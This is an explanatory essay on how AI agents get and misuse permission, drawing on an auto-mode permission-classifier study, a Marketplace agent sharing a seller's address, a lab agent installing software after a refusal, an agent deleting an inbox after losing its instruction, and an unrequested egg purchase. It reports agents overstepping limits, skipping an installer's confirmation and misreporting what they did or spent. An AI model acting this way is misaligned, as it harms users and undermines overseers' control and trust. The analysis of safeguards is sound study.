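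Independent researchers found a far higher miss rate on requests designed to be unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting stale branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied how specific the wording was, how many things the request could refer to, and whether the system was low-risk or high-risk. The wording ranged from a user naming the job to cancel to a user remarking that her stale job "could use attention". For each request, a fixed answer key listed the items the user had authorized the agent to touch.

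In auto mode, Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorized actions (about 20%). Another AI model judged the actions against the answer key, and a person who checked a sample of 50 agreed with it on 44.

Ji and colleagues stress that the 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads are very different. Their test places permitted and forbidden items with similar names next to each other, which rarely happens in ordinary programming. They also tested a version from the spring of 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in daily use. But an agent has to presume the most when a request is vague and has several possible targets, and in this test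 neither the agent nor the classifier reliably worked out what the user had permitted.

### Where the default stands now

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, at first only for Team plans whose administrator had approved it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported. The company called it a middle path between approving every action by hand and checking nothing. Its engineering report said that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

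On August 14 auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The experiment is the main reason Anthropic gives for extending it so widely. It supports the choice of default fairly well, because a default has to suit people who never change their settings, and most of them probably don't read the prompts. Users who review carefully can still switch back, and Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

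Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. Unattended runs started by a script begin in Manual mode, and Claude Code then refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged that approval in advance. Organizations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law also start in Manual mode. Users who have set a different default keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

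Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also says that users of auto mode on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, although early adopters may have been more productive anyway.

The customers Vorwerck interviewed are enthusiastic, as one would expect on a company's own blog, but even they keep some decisions for themselves. Kunsman does so for his production systems. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he approves each review before it is sent. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to act for him when he is communicating with another person. All three can undo a bad edit,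 but not a message that a colleague has already read.

That distinction will matter more as auto mode spreads beyond programming. On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise organizations would follow after their administrators were notified. The company notes that its published data is about Claude Code. A programmer can find and reverse edits in version control, but a person who uses Claude for email and calendar has no similar way to take back an invitation that six people have already received.

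## Standing permissions: "always allow" and what users do with it

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto YouTuber who reviews consumer technology, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and, as an experiment, let Meta's new AI agent, Muse, deal with the buyers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse agreed on a sale by itself and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late in the evening, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about it, so nobody came down, and the buyer left after about 20 minutes.

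Robb gave Muse an "always allow" permission when he first connected it to Marketplace. He thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing his address.

The reports give different prices for the keyboard. Mint says Muse accepted a $600 offer. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which describes Robb's screenshots, gives a listing price of 15 Canadian dollars, and Lautier's *L'IA Muse de Meta envoie un parfait inconnu chez cet utilisateur* reports that Muse accepted 10. The lower figures seem more likely, since Robb complained of a lowball price and few people would pay $600 for a used keyboard.

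### What Robb had allowed

Meta at first suggested that Robb had probably agreed to what happened. David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that in similar cases Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had shown up.

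He then reviewed the records with Meta, and they supported part of the company's account. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Muse had asked during setup for permission to message interested buyers, either once or always, and Robb had chosen "Allow Always". The messages used a template containing the pickup address he had typed in himself. Meta concluded that Muse had not broken its privacy rules. Robb says the company promised to explain more clearly what the permission covers.

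One click on "Allow Always" had to support several different actions, and it supports some much better than others:

| What Muse did | What Robb had done that might cover it | Was it authorized? |
|---|---|---|
| Answered buyers' questions | Allowed messages to buyers | Yes, expressly |
| Gave out his address | Entered it for pickups and allowed messages that contained it | On paper, though he didn't realize it |
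| Accepted a low price | Allowed messages, and hoped to avoid the bargaining | Doubtful |
| Arranged a pickup without telling him | Allowed messages | No |
| Said that he was at home | Allowed messages | No |

The price is the hardest of these to judge. A permission to send messages literally covers a message that accepts an offer, and Robb had wanted Muse to spare him some of the bargaining. But a seller who grants that permission has not said what price he would accept. A minimum price would have settled this, if Muse had respected it. Robb did set a minimum for another item, and Muse seemingly told a buyer that he would take $100 less than that, an error that Meta acknowledged.

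The pickup is an easier case. The sale couldn't be completed unless Robb came downstairs with the keyboard, so telling him was a necessary step in the task, and no reasonable agent could have believed that he wanted to be left out.

Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, which retells a *Guardian* report, says that Robb later asked Muse for an explanation. Muse answered that he had entered his address as the pickup location and separately approved automatic replies, and that it had wrongly taken the two together as permission to send the address to buyers. It added that it had never asked for consent. This is a plausible description of the mistake, because people rarely think about what two harmless settings permit in combination, but it is weak evidence of what happened. A language model can write a convincing apology without any record of why it acted, and Meta's records show that Muse did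 ask for permission to send the messages.

Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and had some friends test whether it obeyed. Muse gave the address to five more people. If the standing permission was still on, his instruction changed only what the model was supposed to do, and the software had no rule to block the messages. Yan mentions a similar accident, in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

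### What products let users choose

Robb's choice between "once" and "always" is common. Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and compared five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the survey, commercial products often make people choose between approving actions by hand, which is tiring, and letting a language model decide, which gives them little insight or control. Michael and Roesner also found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

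Some products offer more choices. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, let users approve an action once, or for a session or longer. Claude Code users can write rules for particular commands, but in practice many of those rules allow nearly everything.

Researchers have tried to make reusable approvals more precise. Yan describes a system, Conleash, that reuses an approval only for the same tool and only when the inputs fall within set limits. Another system, Janus, turns a single decision into a broader rule. Its developers tested it with simulated users and found that a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one, which is roughly what happened to Robb.

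### When people write their own rules

Yan tested whether ordinary people would protect themselves better with rules of their own. The 113 participants, all US residents who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, from an inbox and a calendar to a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

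Each participant used one of three designs. Some approved or refused every action. Others worked with a model that let some actions through and sent the rest to them. The model sorted the actions well. It let through 8 of the 11 required actions and sent the participant the other 3 and all 7 overreach actions.

The remaining participants set a rule of "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five of the required actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

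| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the order and type of action, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the reviewing model, but this gap was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions.

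The rules also saved less time than one might expect, because participants had to write them first. Yan found no reliable time saving compared with approving everything. A longer trial might find one, since a person writes the rules once and can benefit from them every day.

### Why "ask" settles nothing in advance

The 35 people in the rules group wrote 140 rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16, and "do it automatically" for only 10.

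"Ask" postpones each decision until the assistant is waiting for an answer, though it sounds like a careful middle choice between the other two. If a user sets it for spending and the assistant then proposes the lounge pass, the assistant can't tell from her rule whether she wants it. She has to decide on the spot, as she would have without any rule.

The 7 overreach actions gave the rules group 245 chances to stop something, and most of the overreach got through at the prompts:

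| Rule | Overreach actions covered | Went through | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through. The other 15 were accidents like Robb's, in which an agent acts on a broad "always" rule. There were so few mainly because few participants wrote such rules.

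It is not clear why people with rules approved so many more prompts. Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people, which would raise the approval rate. That can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the actions that "never" blocked, 60% of all overreach went through in the rules group, compared with 40% for people who approved each action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already done the checking, but Yan's data aren't enough to test this.

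It is also debatable how much of this was harmful. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not require it, whether or not the participant wanted it. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and presses "Allow" has authorized the insurance and may be glad to have it. Nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Even if actions that users approve are not overreach in the strict sense, the result shows that a rule of "ask" does little to keep an agent to its original task.

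Some evidence suggests that not all the approvals were considered choices. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions, such as whether the assistant should buy an optional pass they hadn't asked for. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to such a question but later got a prompt for the action because their rule was "ask". They approved 24 of those actions. Some may have changed their minds when they saw a specific offer at a specific price, and others may have clicked without much thought.

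Participants felt equally in control in all three designs, so a company that only surveyed user satisfaction would not find out that one design let much more through than the others.

### How far the experiment reaches

The actions were scripted, so a participant who let the assistant delete an old timesheet lost nothing. People might read prompts about their own bank account more carefully, or they might tire of prompts after several weeks. An 11-minute session can't show either effect.

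The four categories were also broad. "Delete something" covered moving a promotional email to the trash, which the day's tasks required, and permanently deleting the timesheet, which they did not. "Automatically" would have allowed both and "never" would have blocked both, so "ask" was a sensible answer. The "never" rules did stop 11 required actions. But broad categories don't fully explain why people chose "ask". Every private-information action in the script was overreach, so "never" would have been the right rule there, yet 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask". They did not know which actions would come up, and neither does anyone who sets a rule for a real assistant.

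Yan recruited some participants later and, instead of assigning them randomly, put them all in the rules group to bring it closer in size to the other two. Without them, the rules group had 16 people and still blocked 25 points less overreach than people who approved each action, so the late recruits did not create the gap.

Rules in plain language also require the system to decide which actions each rule covers. The experiment fixed these categories in advance, but a real system has to work them out from the descriptions of its tools. Yan built a program that did this with a language model and simulated "never" rules for each kind of action. The program failed to block 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. When it sent doubtful cases to the user, the first figure fell to 11% and the second rose to 7%. An assistant might therefore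 still be able to use a publishing tool after its user has forbidden it to publish anything.

### Predicting what users would allow

If people put off most decisions, software could try to predict them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes an attempt to do this with 205 online participants, who imagined they were training a future personal assistant. In scenarios about health, finance and entertainment, they decided which of their data the assistant could share with outside tools. The researchers warned them that some tools might be dishonest or collect more data than necessary.

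Participants' choices depended on the kind of data, the situation and how much they cared about privacy. They often gave permissions that were too broad or too narrow, but each person was fairly consistent in similar situations. After the assistant made mistakes, fewer participants gave it permissions that applied automatically. This is sensible, since a standing permission depends partly on the agent's record, and it suggests that an agent that misuses a permission should ask whether the permission still holds. Muse could have asked this on the night of the failed pickup, but it only promised to be stricter.

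The researchers then built a program that predicted each person's decisions. It combined a language model that looked at the person's earlier choices with the method online shops use to recommend products, which infers a person's choices from those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. When it predicted only where it was confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left many decisions open. For people with no history, accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four requests improved it by 10.8%.

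About 93% of the program's positive predictions were correct. If "positive" means a decision to share, as seems likely, then people would have wanted to withhold about seven of every 100 items the program shared on its own. That error rate might be acceptable for a taste in films, but it is far too high for medical records. The method also bases part of its guess on other people's choices, which don't show what this user has conveyed to her assistant. Such a prediction is a good reason to suggest a rule to her, but the rule becomes a permission only when she accepts it.

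### What repeated approvals are worth

Programs that learn from a user's earlier choices treat those choices as deliberate. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and about a fifth said they approved them by default. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the share who read the requests carefully is probably lower.

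One interviewee said the permission requests were worrying at first, but that after many similar ones "I stopped caring". Another, with three hours left to deliver a piece of work, planned to read nothing and only test the result. Salerno and colleagues base their warning about repeated approvals on answers like these. The approval record is the same whether a user has checked 30 requests and found them all harmless or has stopped looking.

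Many survey respondents also wanted limits on what agents could do, not just fewer prompts. Of the respondents, 22.4% refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time. Others gave blanket approval but kept certain tools, passwords or sensitive code off-limits. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, and 81.3% were more willing when the request had clear limits. More than half would never let an agent into their email or other personal information. The respondents were volunteers who work with software, and the researchers contacted many of them through their own networks, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users.

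An agent can overreach even when its access is clearly limited. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others too. It stayed within its permission but went beyond the task. The user also needed to limit what the agent could use its access for, which a folder setting can't do.

Repeated approvals are a good reason for an agent to ask for a standing permission. If a user has approved eight messages to her colleague Marta, her assistant could ask, "May I send Marta messages about this project without checking?" She can then consider the consequences and decide once. Yan suggests this approach: the system proposes a narrow rule based on a pattern of approvals, such as a rule for a single recipient, and the user confirms it. Messages to anyone new would still need approval.

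### What makes a standing permission fair evidence of consent

Robb's "Allow Always" was real consent to something, and a developer can reasonably rely on such a click if the user could tell what it covered. Suppose that Muse had shown him this instead:

> Muse will answer messages about this keyboard until Sunday. It may give buyers your home address and accept any offer of $12 or more. It will check with you before it agrees to a pickup time.

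This is much better evidence of what he wants, because it names one item, sets a price limit and mentions the address, which is the part he would most likely have changed. It is also short enough to read. More than half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey wanted finer controls of this sort.

When permissions are narrow, the user has to give more of them. She could easily end up with 40 small rules that she doesn't remember, which is hardly better than one broad rule. Narrow permissions are therefore most valuable where a mistake would be hard to undo. Robb could safely give a general permission to answer "Is it still available?" on all his listings, but he needed to decide separately about his address.

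Users should see the consequences of a setting when they choose it. Yan proposes that a settings page preview some actions that "ask" would bring back as prompts and estimate how often that would happen. The same kind of preview would work for "always". Muse could have shown Robb three sample replies, one with his address filled in, so he could see what his two settings would do together. The preview has to include an awkward case, because harmless samples would only reassure him.

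An expiry date limits the damage a forgotten permission can do. The permission for the keyboard can end automatically once the keyboard is sold. A stockbroker's discretion over time and price likewise lapses at the end of the business day, unless the customer has extended it in a signed statement. A permission to manage a calendar has no natural end, so the assistant could bring it up again after a few months, or sooner if the user has reversed several of its changes.

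Withdrawing a permission should be at least as easy as granting it, and must change the rule that the software enforces. When Robb wrote that Muse should stop sharing his address, the program around the model should have turned the permission off, or at least shown him the setting and asked whether to turn it off. Users can hardly withdraw a permission they can't find, and one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees wanted a permanent place to see which permissions are active.

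Withdrawing a permission can't undo what an agent has already read, so permission to read needs to be narrow from the start. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card account immediately takes in all past transactions. The survey respondents' comfort with read-only access is reasonable for a folder of code but much less so for a mailbox.

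A short delay can help when a rule allows an action the user may not expect. Yan suggests a countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. If the Lisbon user has a rule that lets her assistant manage her calendar, the assistant could announce that in 30 minutes it will move her dentist appointment. She doesn't have to approve the change, and she can cancel it with one click before the dentist hears about it.

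A countdown treats a user's silence as permission, but silence is normally poor evidence of what someone wants. It is better evidence if she agreed to the arrangement earlier and knows that the assistant will go ahead unless she cancels. She also has to have seen the notice. A 30-minute countdown that starts at 2 a.m. could end while she is asleep, so the time should run only while she is likely to be awake and looking at her phone. For an action that can't be undone, such as giving a stranger her home address, the assistant should wait for her answer however long that takes.

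## An agent that took "continue" as permission to install software

Robb had clicked "Allow Always" before Muse sold his keyboard. An AI agent at the University of Cincinnati installed software with only an ambiguous "continue" from its user, who had decided six hours earlier not to install it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs the incident from chat and command logs.

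The university's Digital Epidemiology Lab used six AI agents. The main one ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations, and exchanged messages with the head of the lab on Telegram. It could run nearly any command on its computer, and no program checked the commands first. A second agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the main agent's work, but only when the head of the lab opened a session.

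### Twelve minutes

The head of the lab had shown both agents a command-line tool for Google's office software. The main agent recommended "immediate installation". The reviewing agent objected that nobody had checked the tool's security and that the lab had no clear need for it, and the user agreed to hold off. The reviewing agent then told the main agent in writing to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

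Six hours later the user forwarded a social-media thread about the same tool for discussion. He then asked whether the agent had any insights, as he routinely did at the end of the day. It replied that the lab's systems were "brittle", citing real faults from that day. It said that the tool was the solution and that the team's feedback loop was its core strength. The user wrote "continué", which in his mixture of English and Spanish usually meant "keep talking". The agent answered in Spanish that with his approval it would install the tool, and it ran the first command in the same turn.

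The log gives these times, counted from the moment he forwarded the thread:

| Minute | What the agent tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Installing the tool's components for the lab's agents | The installer asked for confirmation, which the agent couldn't give, so the command aborted |
| 4 | The same command, with an option that skips the confirmation | It added 107 components and overwrote the registry that listed the lab's own 17 |
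| 6 | Signing in to the tool | The computer couldn't find the program |
| 7 | Installing the program for the whole computer | Success |
| 9 | Signing in again | The sign-in needed Google's cloud software |
| 10 | Installing that software with an administrator command | The agent had no administrator rights |

At about minute 12, the user asked what the agent was installing and told it to stop. It stopped and blamed its misreading of "continué". If the last command had worked, the agent would probably have gone on to set up credentials for email, calendar and cloud services, which it could not previously reach.

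The next day the main agent reported the episode to the reviewing agent as a technical failure caused by a missing program. The reviewing agent found the program that the main agent had installed for the whole computer, removed it, and sent a formal correction. The lab also adopted a strict rule about system changes. All of the main agent's changes were reversible, but the first review missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which a fuller search found only three days after the incident.

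### What "continué" could have meant

Cuadros and Maiga are of two minds about the word. They call it genuinely ambiguous, since the agent had just presented the tool as a solution, but they also write that "continue" does not mean "install". (Strictly speaking, *continué* means "I continued" and the command would be *continúe*, which is a reminder of how casually people type in a chat.)

The second view seems better. A short reply gets most of its meaning from what came before it, and the agent had not asked whether to install anything. The user had asked for insights and the agent had given three, so "continue" most naturally meant that he wanted more of them. He might also have wanted to hear more about the tool. Even if the word was a sign of enthusiasm, the agent would have had to guess what he was enthusiastic about, because the third insight concerned the team's feedback loop.

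The agent's answer would have been a reasonable request for permission if the agent had waited for a reply. The user could have written "no, I meant go on" in a few seconds. Instead, the agent announced his approval and ran the command in the same turn, so he had no chance to correct the misunderstanding first.

### The earlier refusal

The refusal should have settled the matter even if "continué" had sounded more like permission. It was specific to this tool, it was six hours old, and the agent had acknowledged it. Under agency law's standard of reasonable understanding, a vague word could hardly reverse a specific decision made the same day.

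Nobody had decided to install the tool, though the agent had some reason to think the user might be open to it. People sometimes forward an article about an idea they have rejected because they are reconsidering it. Also, according to the lab's records, the user agreed to "defer" the installation, while according to the message to the main agent, he had decided against it. A deferred decision invites more discussion than a final one, but either way, someone still had to decide to install the tool.

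In a debrief after the incident, the agent said the thread was significant new evidence that surely overrode the order to stand down. But the reviewing agent had objected that nobody had checked the tool's security and that the lab didn't need it. The thread, advertising "100+ Agent Skills, Right Out of the Box", addressed neither objection. Even a thorough security audit would only have justified asking the user again about installing the tool.

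### Each step made the next one necessary

The main agent treated each obstacle as a technical problem. When the installer required confirmation, the agent used an option that supplied the "yes" automatically. Cuadros and Maiga point out that the confirmation was an ordinary feature of the software, not a safety measure. Still, it was the only step that normally required a person to agree, and the agent bypassed it within a minute.

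Incidental authority, which extends to necessary steps, can mislead an agent in a long chain of actions. The agent needed to sign in to use the tool, needed the program to sign in, and needed the cloud software for the program. But it had no authority for the first step, so it had none for the steps that followed.

If the user had clearly approved the installation, the agent could have added the components without asking again, though it should have warned him that this would overwrite the registry. The later steps would still have needed his permission, because installing a program for the whole computer affects work outside the project, signing in opens his accounts, and administrator rights allow changes to almost anything on the machine. Someone who agrees to try a tool has not obviously agreed to any of these. Cuadros and Maiga recommend separate authorization each time an agent moves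 to a more powerful kind of access.

An agent can avoid four separate interruptions by reading the installation guide first, listing the steps, and asking once. If it discovers a new requirement halfway through, as this one did when the sign-in failed, it has already had to stop, so asking adds little delay.

### The "directive weighting error"

The main agent's guidelines told it to "ask first" about "anything you're uncertain about" and to "be resourceful before asking". They did not rank these instructions or mention software installation.

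Cuadros and Maiga call this a *directive weighting error*, meaning that the agent let a general instruction to be useful outweigh a specific prohibition because the forwarded thread had made the general instruction more prominent. They think the agent faced a real ambiguity and resolved it wrongly.

That is fair about the guidelines, which left it unclear whether the agent could install software in general, but less convincing about this tool. An employee whose boss tells her to be resourceful, and also not to buy a certain machine, can follow both orders. The agent's instructions conflict only if it reads the general one as permission to override specific ones.

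Another weakness of the "ask first" rule is that it depends on the agent's uncertainty. An agent that is wrongly sure it has approval won't ask, even though this is when asking would help most. A rule that names the action, such as "ask before you install anything", applies no matter how sure the agent is.

"Directive weighting error" is a descriptive label, and nobody measured any weights. The published logs show that the agent acknowledged the refusal, but only its own later account indicates that it considered the refusal and set it aside. It may instead have lost track of the refusal. Cuadros and Maiga accept that the lab's permissive set-up may explain much of the incident, and that models are imperfect at resolving conflicting instructions. The agent had also wanted the tool before it saw the thread. The lab had run the agent with the same access for only about two weeks without a similar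 incident, which is too short to tell how often such incidents happen. Cuadros and Maiga suggest an experiment that varies what the agent reads and keeps everything else the same.

Cuadros built and operated the system and took part in the incident, as he and Maiga disclose. They therefore rely on logs where they can, though readers see only excerpts with some details removed. The evidence supports the order of events much better than it supports the explanation of the agent's behaviour.

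The agent's explanations deserve the least trust. Its first report, which was unprompted, described a missing program. When the user questioned it in the debrief, it confessed to "a catastrophic error" and "motivated reasoning". The second account is more satisfying, but like Muse's explanation to Robb, it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, within weeks or months of the Cincinnati incident, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, wrote that her agent had deleted her inbox although she had clearly told it to confirm before acting. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent, built with the open-source software OpenClaw, had handled a test inbox properly for weeks. This seems to be the accident Yan mentions.

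Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". Unlike the lab, she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. The agent still announced that it would trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of messages to keep, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and shut it down.

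Yue blamed *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her real inbox was much bigger than the test one, and she believes the summary left out her instruction. The agent had behaved well for weeks, but it had never had to follow the instruction after compaction.

The agent's account doesn't fit hers. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. But her question repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given this answer even if it had lost the instruction. Reports also differ on how much damage it did. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, the agent said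 it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails.

A later experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent review an inbox under the same kind of instruction in 100 sessions. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without approval. After compaction, they sent it a short message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary had dropped the instruction (about 37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived (8%).

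In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that knows only this summary would reasonably take "continue" as an order to delete. Better judgment about what users mean might have helped the Cincinnati agent, which misread the word in a conversation that gave it no permission. It would have done little for this agent, which read the word sensibly but no longer had the instruction that limited it to suggestions.

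Ordinary tests can miss this fault because an agent can finish a job just as well after it has forgotten what it was told not to do. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that the point at which compaction happened barely affected how well two models with very large limits performed their tasks. But it notes that in real sessions, many of the user's instructions exist only in the conversation.

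### What counts as a yes, how long a no lasts, and when to ask again

"Continue" should let an agent carry on with what it is already allowed to do, not give it new permissions. The Cincinnati agent was giving its views, so it could give more of them, and Yue's agent could have gone on suggesting deletions. The word can also authorize a new action if the agent has just named that action and asked about it. If the agent had written "You decided against this tool earlier. Shall I install it after all?" and waited, "continué" would have been a fairly clear answer, at least for the first step.

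A refusal should last until the user lifts it or its subject no longer exists. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same rule for instructions that limit a task. It makes sense for a permission to expire, because the agent then has to ask again. If a refusal expired, the agent would return to its usual behavior and gain a permission the user had withheld, only because time had passed. An old refusal may well be out of date, which is a reason to ask the user whether it still applies.

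To last that long, a refusal has to exist outside the conversation. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that the software enforce refusals instead of passing them on as messages. Wang and colleagues built a program that picks out the user's limits and adds them back after each summary. It kept more than 90% of them, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average. Their main tests inserted invented limits into long conversations, some of which were stitched together from unrelated ones, but summaries also lost most of the limits in real coding tasks. Keeping the text is not always enough. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction.

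After compaction, an agent should therefore ask the user to confirm its permission before it does anything that is hard to undo. It could list the limits it believes still apply and ask whether any are missing. The user would see at once if "don't delete anything yet" was missing from the list.

Yue's request needed even less than that, because her agent could suggest deletions with only the ability to list and read messages. The software could have withheld the ability to delete until she approved the suggestions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she was also having it archive old email in other accounts, so the restriction would have had to apply to one inbox and not the others. Readers told her afterwards that OpenClaw has a built-in command that responds to a plain "stop", but users shouldn't have to know the exact word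 to keep an agent from deleting their email.

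## An agent that bought eggs: who pays for an unrequested purchase

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked an AI agent to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". The agent was Operator, an early OpenAI product that clicked through websites in its own browser. A few minutes later, Fowler got an alert from his credit card app for a purchase on Instacart, a grocery delivery service.

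According to Fowler's column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he gave Operator his address and signed in to his grocery delivery accounts so that it could search them, without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and Operator bought a dozen eggs on Instacart for $13.19. Delivery, service and bag fees, a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee brought the total to $31.43, but Operator told him it had spent $19.68.

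Nothing Fowler said or did permitted the purchase. Operator needed his address and accounts to compare delivered prices, and "I can have delivered" describes the eggs he was looking for. His permission to add eggs to a cart comes closest to allowing it, but he gave that permission to see a price, so Operator's incidental authority ended at the checkout page. Even if he had asked Operator to buy the cheapest eggs, the purchase would have been a poor one, since four dozen from Mercato would have met the minimum at $23.96 before fees.

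OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. The word "occasionally" suggests that the safeguard relied at least partly on the model to ask. If the program had blocked every payment until the user clicked to approve it, the model could not have bought anything without permission.

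### The confirmation step today

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn too, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Its replacement, ChatGPT Work, has a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI still told users to use this browser only on public sites that needed no sign-in or payment, but the browser can now work in signed-in accounts. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT will ask for confirmation in the chat before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or does anything else that could be hard to reverse.

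OpenAI now separates permission to use a website from approval of an action. Even if a user chooses "Always allow" for websites, which OpenAI advises against, ChatGPT should still ask before it pays. Fowler did not have that separation, and neither did Robb, whose "Allow Always" led to the sale of his keyboard.

It is less clear how reliably the confirmation appears. OpenAI says ChatGPT "is designed to" ask, but Operator was also supposed to ask. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the same rule, but its reviewer used the browser to collect data and didn't try to buy anything. A sign-in also lasts until it expires or the user clears it, so if she signs in to an account for a price check, that account and any card saved in it remain available for later tasks.

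### When the money comes from a bank account

American law treats debit and credit cards differently. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. A customer loses at most $50 to an unauthorized transfer if she reports it within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if she reports it within 60 days, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized.

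Most cases depend on how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorized transfer. A transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an *access device* (a card, code or other means of access to her account), until she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized.

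Suppose a man gives his nephew his debit card and PIN and asks him to withdraw $40, and the nephew withdraws $400. Under the official commentary on the rule, the uncle is fully liable, even though the nephew exceeded his authority.

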